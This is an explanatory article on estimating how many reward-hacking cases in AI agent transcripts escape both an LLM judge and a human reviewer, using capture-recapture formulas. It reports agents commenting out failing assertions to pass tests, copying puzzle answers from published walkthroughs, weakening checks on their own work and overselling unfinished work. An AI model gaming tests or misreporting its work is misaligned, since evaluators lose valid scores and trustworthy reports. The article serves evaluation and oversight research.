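# Estimating undetected reward hacking by AI agents from the overlap of two detectors

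## What do two detectors record about the same agent runs?

Capture-recapture is a statistical method from ecology for estimating the size of a population that can't be counted in full. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the lake's fish that were caught the first time. The same reasoning can apply when two searches of the same material each return a partial list. For AI evaluators, that material is the stored records of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to work through a task in many steps. Some agents cheat on their tasks, and no search of the records is sure to find every case.

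### Reward hacking, transcripts and detectors

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a clear example in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini was working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real past bugs in open-source software and scores the fixes with unit tests. In this task, an assertion (a line of code that raises an error when a condition does not hold) was failing because of overlapping keys and values. The bug description suggested adding logic to remove the duplicates. The model instead commented out the assertion so that it no longer ran, and the code passed the tests with the bug still in it.

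The term comes from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and a loophole in a training task can teach the model an unintended solution. In evaluations, the concern is whether the score is valid. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that ran the test above, therefore leaves the model's intentions out of its definition. NIST explains that measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

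CAISI also counts a less obvious kind of cheating. In Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, the agent must find a secret string by breaking into a system or studying some files. Some agents searched the internet for published walkthroughs and copied the string from there. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings, call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, their name for cases like the disabled assertion. Both are reward hacking in the sense above, since a scoring program that checks only the final string gives a copied answer the same score as a solved puzzle.

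Each agent run leaves a transcript, a record of its messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, if the developer keeps it, reasoning. In the o4-mini run, the edit that disabled the assertion appears in a tool call, where anyone reading the transcript can see it. A detector is any procedure that reads a transcript and either flags it as reward hacking or does not.

One common detector is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether a transcript contains reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, includes a full judge prompt. The prompt describes the behaviour, gives examples such as tampering with tests, inserts the transcript, and asks for some reasoning followed by a probability between 0 and 100. Somebody has to choose the value above which a transcript counts as flagged, and a lower value produces more flags from the same readings. The prompt also covers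 sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and sycophancy towards evaluators. A human reviewer looking only for cases like the disabled assertion would be searching for a different set of cases, so the judge and the reviewer need a common definition before anyone compares their lists.

Human transcript review is the other familiar detector. People read all or part of the runs and mark what they find. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combined human labelling with keyword searches and investigations of anomalous scores to build MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts. Together, these methods found 103 unprompted examples of generalised reward hacking. The aim was to collect examples, and the total gives no estimate of how many cases the searches missed.

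Evaluators often have a judge flag transcripts and then have people read the flagged ones. NIST expects evaluators to keep combining the two, since AI tools for transcript review are still new. A person who reads only flagged transcripts is adjudicating, which means making the final decision on whether each one is a true case. Adjudicators can remove cases from the judge's list but can't add any that the judge missed. To serve as a second detector for capture-recapture, a reviewer must search the same transcripts as the judge without knowing which ones it flagged.

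### Why a count of flags is not a count of cases

A detector can flag a transcript that contains no reward hacking (a false flag) or miss one that does. CAISI's logs contain many runs that could draw false flags. On Cybench, every model in the comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, but none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files in eight instances, which had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. These attempts look like cheating, but none produced a high score, so they are not reward hacking under the definition above. A judge that did not separate attempts from successes could return a long list of flags that are almost all false.

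CAISI addressed this by having people validate every instance of successful cheating it reported. This left four confirmed cases on the 40 Cybench tasks, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. A confirmed case is a flagged transcript found on adjudication to contain reward hacking. Validation does not reduce the second error, though, and NIST acknowledges that its search may have missed cases. Hamin and Edelman therefore present their rates as lower bounds. The rates were 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to exploit a known software vulnerability but some crashed the target server instead.

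A lower bound can be far below the true number. The Meerkat audit found nearly four times as many reward hacks on Cybench as earlier audits had. Differences in the runs or in the definition of reward hacking may explain some of that gap. But if the audits were broadly comparable, the earlier ones missed close to three quarters of the hacks Meerkat found, and their counts depended as much on how well they searched as on how the agents behaved. Meerkat's total may also be too low, because it includes only the hacks that one audit found.

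An LLM judge working at scale can err in either direction. A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding transcripts looked for two behaviours related to reward hacking. One was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work, for instance by deleting a failing test or loosening an assertion. The other was overselling, in which the agent leads the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is. The study reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, where "severe" meant flagrant conduct or serious consequences.

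Those percentages come from the verdicts of a judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using a detailed rubric. The researchers tested the rubric on 100 randomly sampled runs, read cases that the judge had called severe, compared its verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, and had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict. These checks give some protection against false flags among the severe cases but provide less evidence about misses. The researchers found omissions hard to catch, such as an agent declaring its work ready to merge without having launched a required review, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that was not there. The rubric also has a field for "tough calls", transcripts on which repeated judging would come out each way about half the time, so a second reading by the same judge could change the count. The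 1.9% figure is therefore the rate at which this judge returned a particular verdict, and the rate of the behaviour itself might be higher or lower.

### The two-by-two table

With a second detector, the evaluator can see which cases both detectors found. Let T be the known number of transcripts in the set, and let N be the unknown number that contain reward hacking. Each transcript counts at most once, so a run with three separate exploits is one case, while five runs that use the same loophole are five cases. The first detector is the LLM judge and the second is the human reviewer. Let n1 be the number of confirmed cases that the judge found, n2 the number that the reviewer found, and m the number that both found. The N true cases fall into four cells, depending on whether both detectors, only the judge, only the reviewer, or neither found them.

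| | Reviewer found it | Reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge found it** | both: m | judge only: n1 − m | n1 |
| **Judge missed it** | reviewer only: n2 − m | neither: unknown | N − n1 |
| **Total** | n2 | N − n2 | N |

Three of the cells add up to the union, the number of confirmed cases that at least one detector found. The union equals n1 + n2 − m, because adding n1 and n2 counts the m shared cases twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a set of 1,000 transcripts the judge found 40 confirmed cases and the reviewer found 30, including 20 that both found. Then the judge alone found 20, the reviewer alone found 10, and the union is 50.

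The "neither" cell holds N − (n1 + n2 − m) cases. No one can observe this number, because a true case enters the records only when a detector flags it. In the example, it could be zero or in the hundreds. It differs from the number of transcripts that neither detector flagged, which is easy to count but includes both missed cases and honest runs in unknown proportions. Capture-recapture estimates the "neither" cell from the other three. Adding the cases that at least one detector flagged gives an estimate of N. Each detector's recall, the share of all true cases that it finds, can then be estimated as n1/N for the judge and n2/N for the reviewer. Ecologists call this quantity the capture probability.

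Finding the overlap requires comparing the two detectors' lists case by case, because their totals do not determine it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a setting in which models had permission to hack and produced 505 confirmed reward hacks in 677 attempts. One review cleared 33 of the 505 and caught 472, while a separate programmatic audit of the execution passed 38 and caught 467. If the review's 33 misses are all among the audit's 38, both checks missed the same 33 cases and the overlap is 467. If the two sets of misses share no cases, every hack was caught by at least one check and the overlap is 434. Any overlap between 434 and 467 is also possible, even though the total number of hacks, N, is known to be 505.

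Estimating the fourth cell from the three observed cells requires three conditions. The population must be closed, meaning that the set of true cases does not change between the two searches. The detectors must be independent, meaning that a true case found by one detector is as likely as any other true case to be found by the second. The cases counted in n1, n2 and m must include no false flags. Independence is the hardest condition to meet, partly because of unequal detectability, where some true cases are easier to find than others and tend to end up on both lists.

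### Published uses

As of October 2026, no published study appears to use capture-recapture to estimate how many reward hacks in a set of agent transcripts went undetected. In agent research, the method has appeared as a task for the agent. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a run in which an AI system was instructed to estimate a number of documents by capture-recapture. The system named the method in its answer but never ran it, and its total was roughly a tenth of the true value of 1,505. A corrected run used part of its budget for extra measurement and applied a related estimator, Chao1. This gave an estimate of about 1,498 documents for one of the sources, for which the system had first asserted 100.

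Other researchers use the overlap between several detectors differently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) counts an episode as reward hacking when at least three of six detectors agree. In 18.3% of the episodes that the detectors labelled, only one or two raised a flag, and these were often subtle or new forms of hacking. The vote excludes such episodes, whereas capture-recapture uses confirmed cases found by only one detector as the main evidence that others remain unfound. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) directly measures the recall of the union, which is the fraction of defective programs that at least one of several AI readings blocks, and reports it only alongside the false alarm rate. It can measure recall directly because the defects are known in advance, which is seldom true of transcripts from ordinary use.

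The two works closest to this reasoning both raise the question of whether detectors miss cases independently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines several detectors of machine-written text to estimate how common such text is, and finds that their misses are moderately correlated, which lowers the estimate. OpenAI has reported that its internal monitor for agents flags every transcript that its employees had independently flagged. That would leave the "reviewer only" cell in the table above empty, but it would not show that the monitor misses nothing. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an assessment of how AI companies check their own agents' transcripts, objects that the result gives outsiders little information if employees catch only the obvious cases.

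## How does the overlap between the two sets of flags give a total?

The simplest capture-recapture formula multiplies the two detectors' counts and divides by the overlap:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. In an invented set of T = 1,000 transcripts, the LLM judge finds n1 = 60 confirmed cases of reward hacking, the human reviewer finds n2 = 45, and m = 30 cases are on both lists. Together they find 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 different cases. The formula gives an estimated total of 60 × 45 / 30 = 90, which implies that about 15 cases escaped both detectors.

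Three arguments lead to this formula. All assume that the detectors are independent, but the assumption plays a different role in each, and comparing these roles makes the assumption easier to judge.

### Using one list to estimate the other detector's recall

The judge's recall is n1/N, which the evaluator can't compute without knowing N but can estimate from the reviewer's list. The judge found 30 of the reviewer's 45 cases, or two thirds. If the judge is as likely to find a case on the reviewer's list as any other case, then it found about two thirds of all the cases. It found 60, so the total is about 90.

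In symbols, m/n2 ≈ n1/N, which rearranges to the formula above. In *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, Schwarz (2025) derives the estimator this way for fisheries.

The argument also works with the detectors swapped. The reviewer found 30 of the judge's 60 cases, which puts the reviewer's recall at 50%. The reviewer's 45 cases are then half of the total, which is again 90. Unlike fish in a lake, which someone has to mark before the second catch, transcripts already have identifiers, so the two detectors can read them in either order or at the same time.

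The estimate of the judge's recall, m/n2, does not contain n1, so an evaluator can report it without knowing the total number of cases. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the automated checks on a food-ordering agent, which included an LLM judge, with a human review of the same conversations. In one batch, the reviewers confirmed 9 recurring problems and the automated checks had caught 2 of them, a recall of 22%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, because there were so few problems.

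Zhang and colleagues treat the human review as exhaustive, so they take the total to be 9. If the reviewers missed some problems, 22% might still be a reasonable estimate of the checks' recall, provided the nine problems they found were typical of the rest. But estimating the total would require knowing how many real problems the checks caught that the reviewers did not. If there had been two, n1 would be 4 and the estimated total would be 4 × 9 / 2 = 18.

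### Expected counts under independence

The second argument starts from probabilities. Suppose the judge finds each true case with probability p1 and the reviewer finds each with probability p2. On average the judge will find N·p1 cases and the reviewer N·p2. If the detectors are independent, the chance that both find a given case is p1·p2, and the expected overlap is N·p1·p2. Then

(N·p1 × N·p2) / (N·p1·p2) = N

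The two recalls cancel, so the evaluator does not need to know them beforehand. Substituting the observed counts for the expected ones gives 60 × 45 / 30 = 90 again. The evaluator can also solve for the recalls. Dividing the overlap of 30 by the reviewer's 45 gives p1 = 2/3, and dividing it by the judge's 60 gives p2 = 1/2.

One detector is not enough because its count can't separate the number of cases from the detection rate. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) make this point about factory inspectors in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. The judge's 60 cases could be all of 60, half of 120 or a tenth of 600. Adding a reviewer brings in one more unknown, p2, and two more counts, n2 and m. There are now three counts for three unknowns, which is just enough to solve for N. The counts can't also test the independence assumption, because any overlap above zero yields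 a solution that fits them perfectly, whether or not the detectors were independent.

Gadrich and Katriel also consider the case where the overlap is unknown. Two cameras may each count the defects on an item, with no way to tell which defects both saw. Given counts for many items, and assuming that defects per item follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of separate chance events), the average number of defects per item is the product of the two cameras' average counts divided by the covariance of those counts. The covariance, which measures how far the two counts rise and fall together from one item to the next, takes the place of m.

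This workaround is rarely needed for transcripts. When the unit is the whole transcript, the overlap is the set of identifiers that appear on both lists. Counting separate exploits within each transcript would be harder, because someone would have to decide whether the judge's "edited the test" and the reviewer's "changed the expected output" describe the same act.

### The missing cell

It is also possible to estimate the "neither" cell directly. Among the 45 cases that the reviewer found, the judge found 30 and missed 15, or two found for each one missed. Under independence, the same ratio should hold among the cases that the reviewer missed. The judge found 30 of those, so it should have missed about 15. In general,

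neither ≈ (judge only × reviewer only) / both = (30 × 15) / 30 = 15

*Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition behind this step as an odds ratio of 1. The odds ratio is (both × neither) / (judge only × reviewer only), and it equals 1 when the judge's odds of finding a case are the same whether or not the reviewer found it.

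Adding the missing cell to the union recovers the earlier formula. Write a for the judge-only cases and b for the reviewer-only cases. The total is then m + a + b + ab/m, which factors into (m + a)(m + b)/m. Since m + a is n1 and m + b is n2, this is n1 × n2 / m. With the estimates filled in, the table for the example looks like this:

| | Reviewer found it | Reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
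| **Judge found it** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Judge missed it** | 15 | about 15 | about 30 |
| **Total** | 45 | about 45 | about 90 |

Together the detectors found 75 of an estimated 90 cases, a combined recall of 83%. The estimated rate of reward hacking is 9.0% of transcripts, compared with 6.0% from the judge's flags alone and 7.5% from the union of both sets. The number of transcripts, T, is needed only to turn the count into a rate. Flag counts of 60 and 45 with an overlap of 30 would give an estimate of 90 cases in a set of 500 transcripts or of 50,000.

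*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports almost the same counts as the example above. Two automated passes over a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, one based on keywords and one on meaning, flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common. The union is again 75, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 49 × 56 / 30, or about 91.5. The paper applies Chapman's small-sample correction, which gives 90.9, or 4.5% of the sample. It does not treat this as a population total, because two classifiers that tend to flag the same markets would make the estimate too low.

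### Why a small overlap implies many missed cases

Suppose the judge still finds 60 cases and the reviewer still finds 45, but the overlap changes. It can't exceed 45, the length of the shorter list.

| Overlap (m) | Union | Estimated missed by both | Estimated total | Judge's recall | Reviewer's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 65 | 2.5 | 67.5 | 89% | 67% |
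| 30 | 75 | 15 | 90 | 67% | 50% |
| 20 | 85 | 50 | 135 | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 95 | 175 | 270 | 22% | 17% |
| 5 | 100 | 440 | 540 | 11% | 8% |

From the top row to the bottom, the union grows from 60 cases to 100, while the estimated number of missed cases grows from 0 to 440. The search in the bottom row was probably less thorough even though it found more cases, so an evaluator who looked only at the union could misjudge it. In that row, the judge found only 5 of the reviewer's 45 cases, so it probably catches about one case in nine, and the 60 cases it found would be about a ninth of the total.

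The top row also needs care, because when every case on the reviewer's list is also on the judge's, as with OpenAI's employees and its monitor, the formula gives the judge's count as the total and estimates that no cases were missed. It does this even if the reviewer's list holds only the obvious cases.

Because the formula divides by m, a change of one transcript in the overlap affects the estimate more when the overlap is small. Removing one transcript from the overlap raises the estimated total from 90 to 93 if m was 30, and from 540 to 675 if m was 5. When m is 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, but Chapman's correction avoids this.

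The number of transcripts also limits how small a believable overlap can be. With n1 = 60 and n2 = 45, an overlap of 2 gives an estimate of 1,350 reward hacks in 1,000 transcripts, which is impossible. The estimate reaches 1,000 at an overlap of 2.7, the average for two lists of these lengths drawn at random from all the transcripts. A smaller overlap therefore points to chance or to detectors that respond to different things, so that each is less likely than average to find a case the other finds.

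Small overlaps occur in real data. Sangnawakij and colleagues use 2012 reports of suicides in Cambodia's two largest Khmer-language newspapers. Both papers reported 12 of the deaths, one paper alone reported 94, and the other alone reported 52. Together they reported 158 deaths, and the missing-cell formula gives 94 × 52 / 12, or about 407, that neither reported. Chapman's correction lowers this to 376. In either case, most of the estimated total is deaths that neither paper reported, and the estimate depends heavily on the 12 shared reports.

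### From fish and ducks to proofreaders

The estimator is named after two people who worked on animals, one of them C. G. Johannes Petersen, a Danish biologist who marked plaice in the 1890s. Schwarz credits him with using the marks to estimate the number of fish in enclosed waters, but this is disputed. *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?* (Goudie and Goudie, 2007) examines the claim that he never used the estimator. *A Note on the History of Mark-Recapture Population Estimates* (1965) quotes a researcher named Dahl, who took the idea from Petersen's work on plaice and tried marking trout to estimate the stock in small lakes. A century before Petersen, Laplace had applied similar reasoning to birth registries to estimate the population of France.

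*Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns* (Lincoln, 1930) shows how to estimate the number of ducks in North America from leg bands. In a hypothetical season, biologists band 5,000 ducks and hunters send back 600 of the bands, or 12%. If hunters report killing about 5 million ducks that season, those should be about 12% of all the ducks, so the total is about 42 million. This is the recall argument from above, with the bands as n1, the season's kill as n2 and the returned bands as m.

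George Polya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) is a closer precedent for two readers of one set of transcripts. In it, two proofreaders independently read the same proofs. One notices A misprints, the other notices B, and C misprints are on both lists. Polya uses the expected-counts argument to estimate how many misprints neither reader noticed. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* writes this estimate as (A − C)(B − C)/C, which is the missing-cell formula. With A = 60, B = 45 and C = 30, it gives the same 15.

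Polya's two proofreaders are a closer analogy to the judge and the reviewer than two fishing trips are, because they read the same text and each misprint has a fixed place on the page, so their lists can be compared. Polya calls independence "an essential assumption" but does not examine when it would hold, though others soon did. In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned that a related model, which assumes a reader is equally likely to notice every misprint, can be extremely misleading if some misprints are easier to notice than others.

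The result had been published before 1976. According to Cut the Knot, readers wrote to the journal to say that Chandra Sekar and Deming had published the same estimate in 1949. They wanted to count births and deaths by comparing two sets of records, such as an official register and a household survey. The problem also appears in the 1958 second edition of William Feller's probability textbook.

Polya's argument and the running example both replace the expected counts with the observed ones and assume, without proof, that the two are close. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, notes that no rigorous theorem supported this step and proves one. For two independent readers with fixed detection rates, the theorem sets a minimum on the share of all possible readings in which AB/C is within a chosen distance of the true number of errors. If that distance is a fixed percentage of the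 true number, the share approaches 100% as the number of errors grows.

The theorem justifies the formula only for large numbers of errors, and 90 is too few. Bounds of this type are very cautious, and the formula is usually much more accurate than they guarantee. But with recalls of two thirds and one half, Klazar's bound guarantees nothing for fewer than 324 errors, and it takes about 86,000 errors to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the truth in 95% of readings. For a set with about 90 reward hacks, the evaluator therefore has to get the margin of error from a standard error or a simulation.

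### Which transcripts did both detectors miss?

The formula estimates how many cases both detectors missed, but not which transcripts contain them. In the running example, 925 of the 1,000 transcripts have no confirmed case, and about 15 of those should contain reward hacking. The formula uses only three counts, so it can't distinguish one of the 925 from another. It can also return a fraction, such as the 2.5 missed cases in the table above.

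The estimated total is enough for some purposes, such as correcting a pass rate. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 runs passed their tests, including all the runs with reward hacking. The raw pass rate is 40%. Counting the 75 confirmed cases as failures lowers it to 32.5%, and counting the estimated 90 as failures lowers it to 31%. The evaluator can report 31% without knowing which 15 additional runs involved reward hacking.

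Other uses need the transcripts themselves. A developer who wants to keep reward hacking out of a model's training data can remove only the 75 confirmed cases. About 15 more remain by this estimate, and finding them would take another search. Someone reading the remaining 925 transcripts in random order would find one about every 62 transcripts, if they recognised every case. The estimate also doesn't show what the missed cases look like. They may use the same exploits as the 75, or an exploit that neither detector can recognise.

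The total can't be divided between models afterward. If half of the transcripts came from one model and half from another, the 15 missed cases aren't necessarily split evenly between them, or in proportion to the confirmed ones. To estimate a total for each model, the evaluator would have to build a separate two-by-two table for each and apply the formula to both. Each table would have a smaller overlap than the combined one.

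## What does Chapman's correction change, and how precise is the estimate?

The Lincoln-Petersen formula is least reliable when the two detectors share only a few cases, which may happen if reward hacking is rare, even with all models pooled. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge finds 8 confirmed cases and the reviewer finds 6, with 2 cases in common. Together they find 12 distinct cases, and the formula gives an estimated total of 8 × 6 / 2 = 24.

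### Why the simple formula runs high

The overlap depends partly on luck. If there are 24 cases, independent detectors that find 8 and 6 of them will share 2 on average, but overlaps of 1 and 3 are also common. An overlap of 1 gives an estimate of 48, which is 24 too high, while an overlap of 3 gives 16, which is only 8 too low. Because these errors don't cancel, the average estimate is too high, at about 27.7. That average excludes the 6% of searches in which the lists have no case in common and the formula divides by zero.

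In 1951 D. G. Chapman proposed a small change that deals with both problems:

N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the rare-hack example, Chapman's estimator gives 9 × 7 / 3 − 1 = 20 instead of 24. In the running example, with counts of 60 and 45 and an overlap of 30, it gives 61 × 46 / 31 − 1 = 89.5 instead of 90. Sangnawakij and colleagues also write the estimator as the union plus (judge only × reviewer only) / (m + 1). This differs from the missing-cell formula only by adding 1 to the overlap, which lowers the estimated number of missed cases from 12 to 8 in the rare-hack example and from 15 to 14.5 in the running example.

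If the true total is 24 and the lists hold 8 and 6 cases, Chapman's estimate averages 23.4 over all possible overlaps, including zero. The small shortfall has an exact formula. For lists of fixed length, the average estimate is

N − (N + 1) × q

where q is the chance of finding no overlap in a slightly larger search, one with N + 1 true cases and lists of n1 + 1 and n2 + 1. If n1 + n2 is at least N, those longer lists have more entries between them than there are cases, so they must share at least one. Then q is zero and the estimator is exactly unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true total. If n1 + n2 is less than N, q is above zero and the average is too low.

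The bias can be severe when the lists are short compared with the total. With lists of 8 and 6, Chapman's formula gives at most 62, when the overlap is zero. If the true total were 62, the average estimate would be about 42, and if it were 200, every estimate would be far too low. Lincoln-Petersen gives at most 48 for these lists, and no estimate when the overlap is zero.

An evaluator doesn't know N, so can check the condition only against the estimate. In the running example, the two lists add up to 105, well above the estimate of 89.5. In the rare-hack example, they add up to 14, below the estimate of 20, so some downward bias is likely. A rule of thumb in *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* (Krebs, 2021) doesn't require N and says that the estimator is nearly unbiased once the overlap reaches about seven. A biologist can fix the length of a list by deciding to stop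 at 50 fish, but nobody decides in advance how many reward hacks a judge will find. For detectors, the result above therefore describes the average over searches that happened to produce lists of the same lengths.

A further correction for the remaining bias divides Chapman's estimate by 1 − e^(−(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/N), using the estimate itself in place of N. It raises the rare-hack figure from 20 to 20.9. Sangnawakij and colleagues found in simulations that this correction could overshoot. With 50 true cases and two detectors that each found 20% of them, Chapman's estimate was 9% too low on average and the corrected one was 10% too high.

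Rivest and Yauck (2023) derive both estimators with Bayesian methods in *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture-Recapture Experiments*. They start with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible total, and then update it with the observed overlap. If every total starts with the same weight, the most likely total after the update is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, rounded down. If the starting weights are roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the total, the most likely total is Chapman's estimate. Adding the 1 therefore amounts to a mild initial preference for smaller totals, which has little influence when the overlap is large.

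### From an estimate to an interval

The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the same detectors repeated the search and only chance changed which cases they caught. In the running example, the variance is 61 × 46 × 30 × 15 / (31² × 32), or about 41, and the standard error is 6.4 cases. The 95% confidence interval based on a normal distribution extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 77 to 102. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals from repeated searches should contain the true total. For the 1,000 transcripts in the example, the interval corresponds to a reward hacking rate between 7.7% and 10.2%.

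In the rare-hack example, the standard error is 6.5 and the same calculation gives an interval of 7 to 33. The lower limit is too low, since the detectors have already found 12 cases.

The normal interval is inaccurate because it is symmetrical and the distribution of estimates is skewed. Krebs illustrates this with a simulated population of 1,000 animals, 400 of them marked. With a second sample of 50 animals, about 20 of them marked, all but 13 of 500 estimates fell between 705 and 1,570. That range extends almost twice as far above the true number as below it. With a second sample of 400, the overlap averaged 160, and all but 22 of 500 estimates fell between 910 and 1,105, a narrower and much more symmetrical range.

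Rivest and Yauck find the same pattern in real counts of ants. In one data set, with an overlap of 7, the standard interval is 3,470 to 15,316, while an interval that allows for the lopsided distribution is about 5,400 to 21,400. In another, with an overlap of 89, the standard interval is 1,803 to 2,495 and the adjusted one is 1,853 to 2,565.

One repair is to build the interval around the logarithm of the number of missed cases. On that scale, the margin of error becomes a factor by which to divide and multiply, so the lower limit for the missed cases can approach zero but can't become negative. The rare-hack example has an estimated 8 missed cases and a variance of 42. The factor is

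exp(1.96 × √(ln(1 + 42/8²))) ≈ 4.0

Dividing 8 by the factor gives about 2, and multiplying 8 by it gives about 32. Adding the 12 known cases to each result gives an interval from 14 to 44.

The lower limit is now a possible total, but the upper limit is too low. If there were 44 cases, independent lists of 8 and 6 would share two or more about 30% of the time, so an overlap of 2 is no reason to reject 44 or even considerably larger totals. The formula only estimates the variance, and with so few shared cases that estimate can be far too small.

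Rivest and Yauck give another version that calculates the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale directly. With a and b again for the judge-only and reviewer-only cases, the variance of the logarithm is about

1/m + 1/a + 1/b + m/(a × b)

In the rare-hack example this is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 2/24 = 1, and half of it comes from the overlap of 2. With the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 12 missed cases, it gives an interval of 14 to 97 for the total number of cases. Adding 0.5 to each of the three counts and subtracting 0.5 from the final limits changes the interval to 13 to 84. Rivest and Yauck report that, in an earlier comparison of many intervals, only this adjusted interval reached its 95% coverage target in every test case.

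| Method | Running example | Rare-hack example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 77 to 102 | 7 to 33 |
| Log interval with Chapman's variance | 81 to 108 | 14 to 44 |
| Log interval with 0.5 added to each count | 81 to 111 | 13 to 84 |

Other methods support the higher limit. Rivest and Yauck's preferred Bayesian interval, which uses an almost uninformative prior, is 13 to 82. In their tests with 20 and 50 true cases, it met the 95% target for nearly all the recalls they tried and was usually shorter than the adjusted log interval. The method Krebs recommends for overlaps of this kind starts from the judge's recall. The judge found 2 of the reviewer's 6 cases, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 10% to 70%. Dividing the judge's 8 cases by these limits gives totals of roughly 11 to 83. The lower limit is again slightly too low, but the upper limit agrees with the others. An evaluator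 with these counts should therefore report an upper limit in the low eighties, even though the estimate is 20.

### One shared case more or less

In the table below, the lists stay at 8 and 6 and only the overlap changes. The intervals are the log intervals with 0.5 added to each count.

| Overlap (m) | Union | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | undefined | 62 | 19 to about 2,100 |
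| 1 | 13 | 48 | 30.5 | 16 to 211 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 13 to 84 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 14.75 | 11 to 47 |

If the detectors shared one case fewer, Chapman's estimate would rise from 20 to 30.5 and the upper limit would more than double. One more shared case would lower the estimate to 14.75, which is still well within the range of totals that an overlap of 2 allows. All four rows could easily come from the same set of transcripts, since with 24 true cases the overlap would fall between 0 and 3 about 93% of the time.

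The estimate of 62 in the top row needs particular caution because, when m is 0, Chapman's formula reduces to (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) − 1, which depends only on the lengths of the lists. Zero overlap suggests that the total is large compared with those lengths but can't show how large, and the upper limit may exceed the number of transcripts in the set. The lower limit of 19 is therefore more useful to report than the estimate.

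### What bootstrap intervals add

A bootstrap replaces the variance formula with simulation. Sangnawakij and colleagues compare three versions and recommend one that fills in the "neither" cell before simulating. In the running example, the filled-in table has 30 cases found by both detectors, 30 found only by the judge, 15 found only by the reviewer and an estimated 14.5 found by neither. Each simulation randomly assigns about 90 cases to the four cells, with probabilities proportional to these counts. It then discards the cases in the "neither" cell, since an evaluator wouldn't see them, and applies Chapman's formula to the rest. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of estimates from thousands of simulations.

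The researchers ran this on populations of 10 to 250 cases and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true total. The results below are for two independent detectors that each find 20% of the cases.

| True cases (N) | Normal interval | Recommended bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 59% | 78% |
| 50 | 73% | 91% |
| 100 | 83% | 93% |
| 250 | 89% | 94% |

The bootstrap interval is better than the normal interval in every row, and the difference is largest where the expected overlap is smallest. With 25 cases, the detectors have only one in common on average, and even the bootstrap interval misses the true total more than a fifth of the time. This is probably partly because Chapman's downward bias, which averaged 24% in that setting, also affects each simulated estimate. Better detectors reduce the problem. When each finds half of 100 cases, the normal interval contains the true total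 92% of the time and the bootstrap interval 94%.

Another version resamples only the observed cases and ignores the missing cell. This holds the size of the union constant, although a repeated search would find a different number of cases. Its intervals were usually less reliable than those of the recommended version. A double bootstrap, which also varies the estimate of the missing cell, performed about as well as the recommended version but took two and a half times as long to run.

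In the Cambodian newspaper reports, 12 deaths appeared in both papers, and Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 534. The normal interval runs from 300 to 769, and the recommended bootstrap interval runs from 360 to 941. Both ends of the bootstrap interval are higher, as they are for the log interval in the rare-hack example.

Sangnawakij and colleagues also report good coverage when the two sources are moderately dependent, but here they measured how often the intervals contained the estimator's average, not the true number of cases. In one simulation with 250 true cases, dependence lowered the average of Chapman's estimate to about 202. The bootstrap intervals contained 202 in 91% of the trials, but that figure doesn't measure how often they contained 250. A bootstrap simulates chance variation in which cases are found, assuming the sources are independent, and no interval in this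 section accounts for the possibility that they aren't.

### When one detector finds nothing

An overlap of zero can also arise because one of the lists is empty. If the judge finds no confirmed cases, then n1 and m are both 0 and Chapman's formula becomes

(0 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = n2

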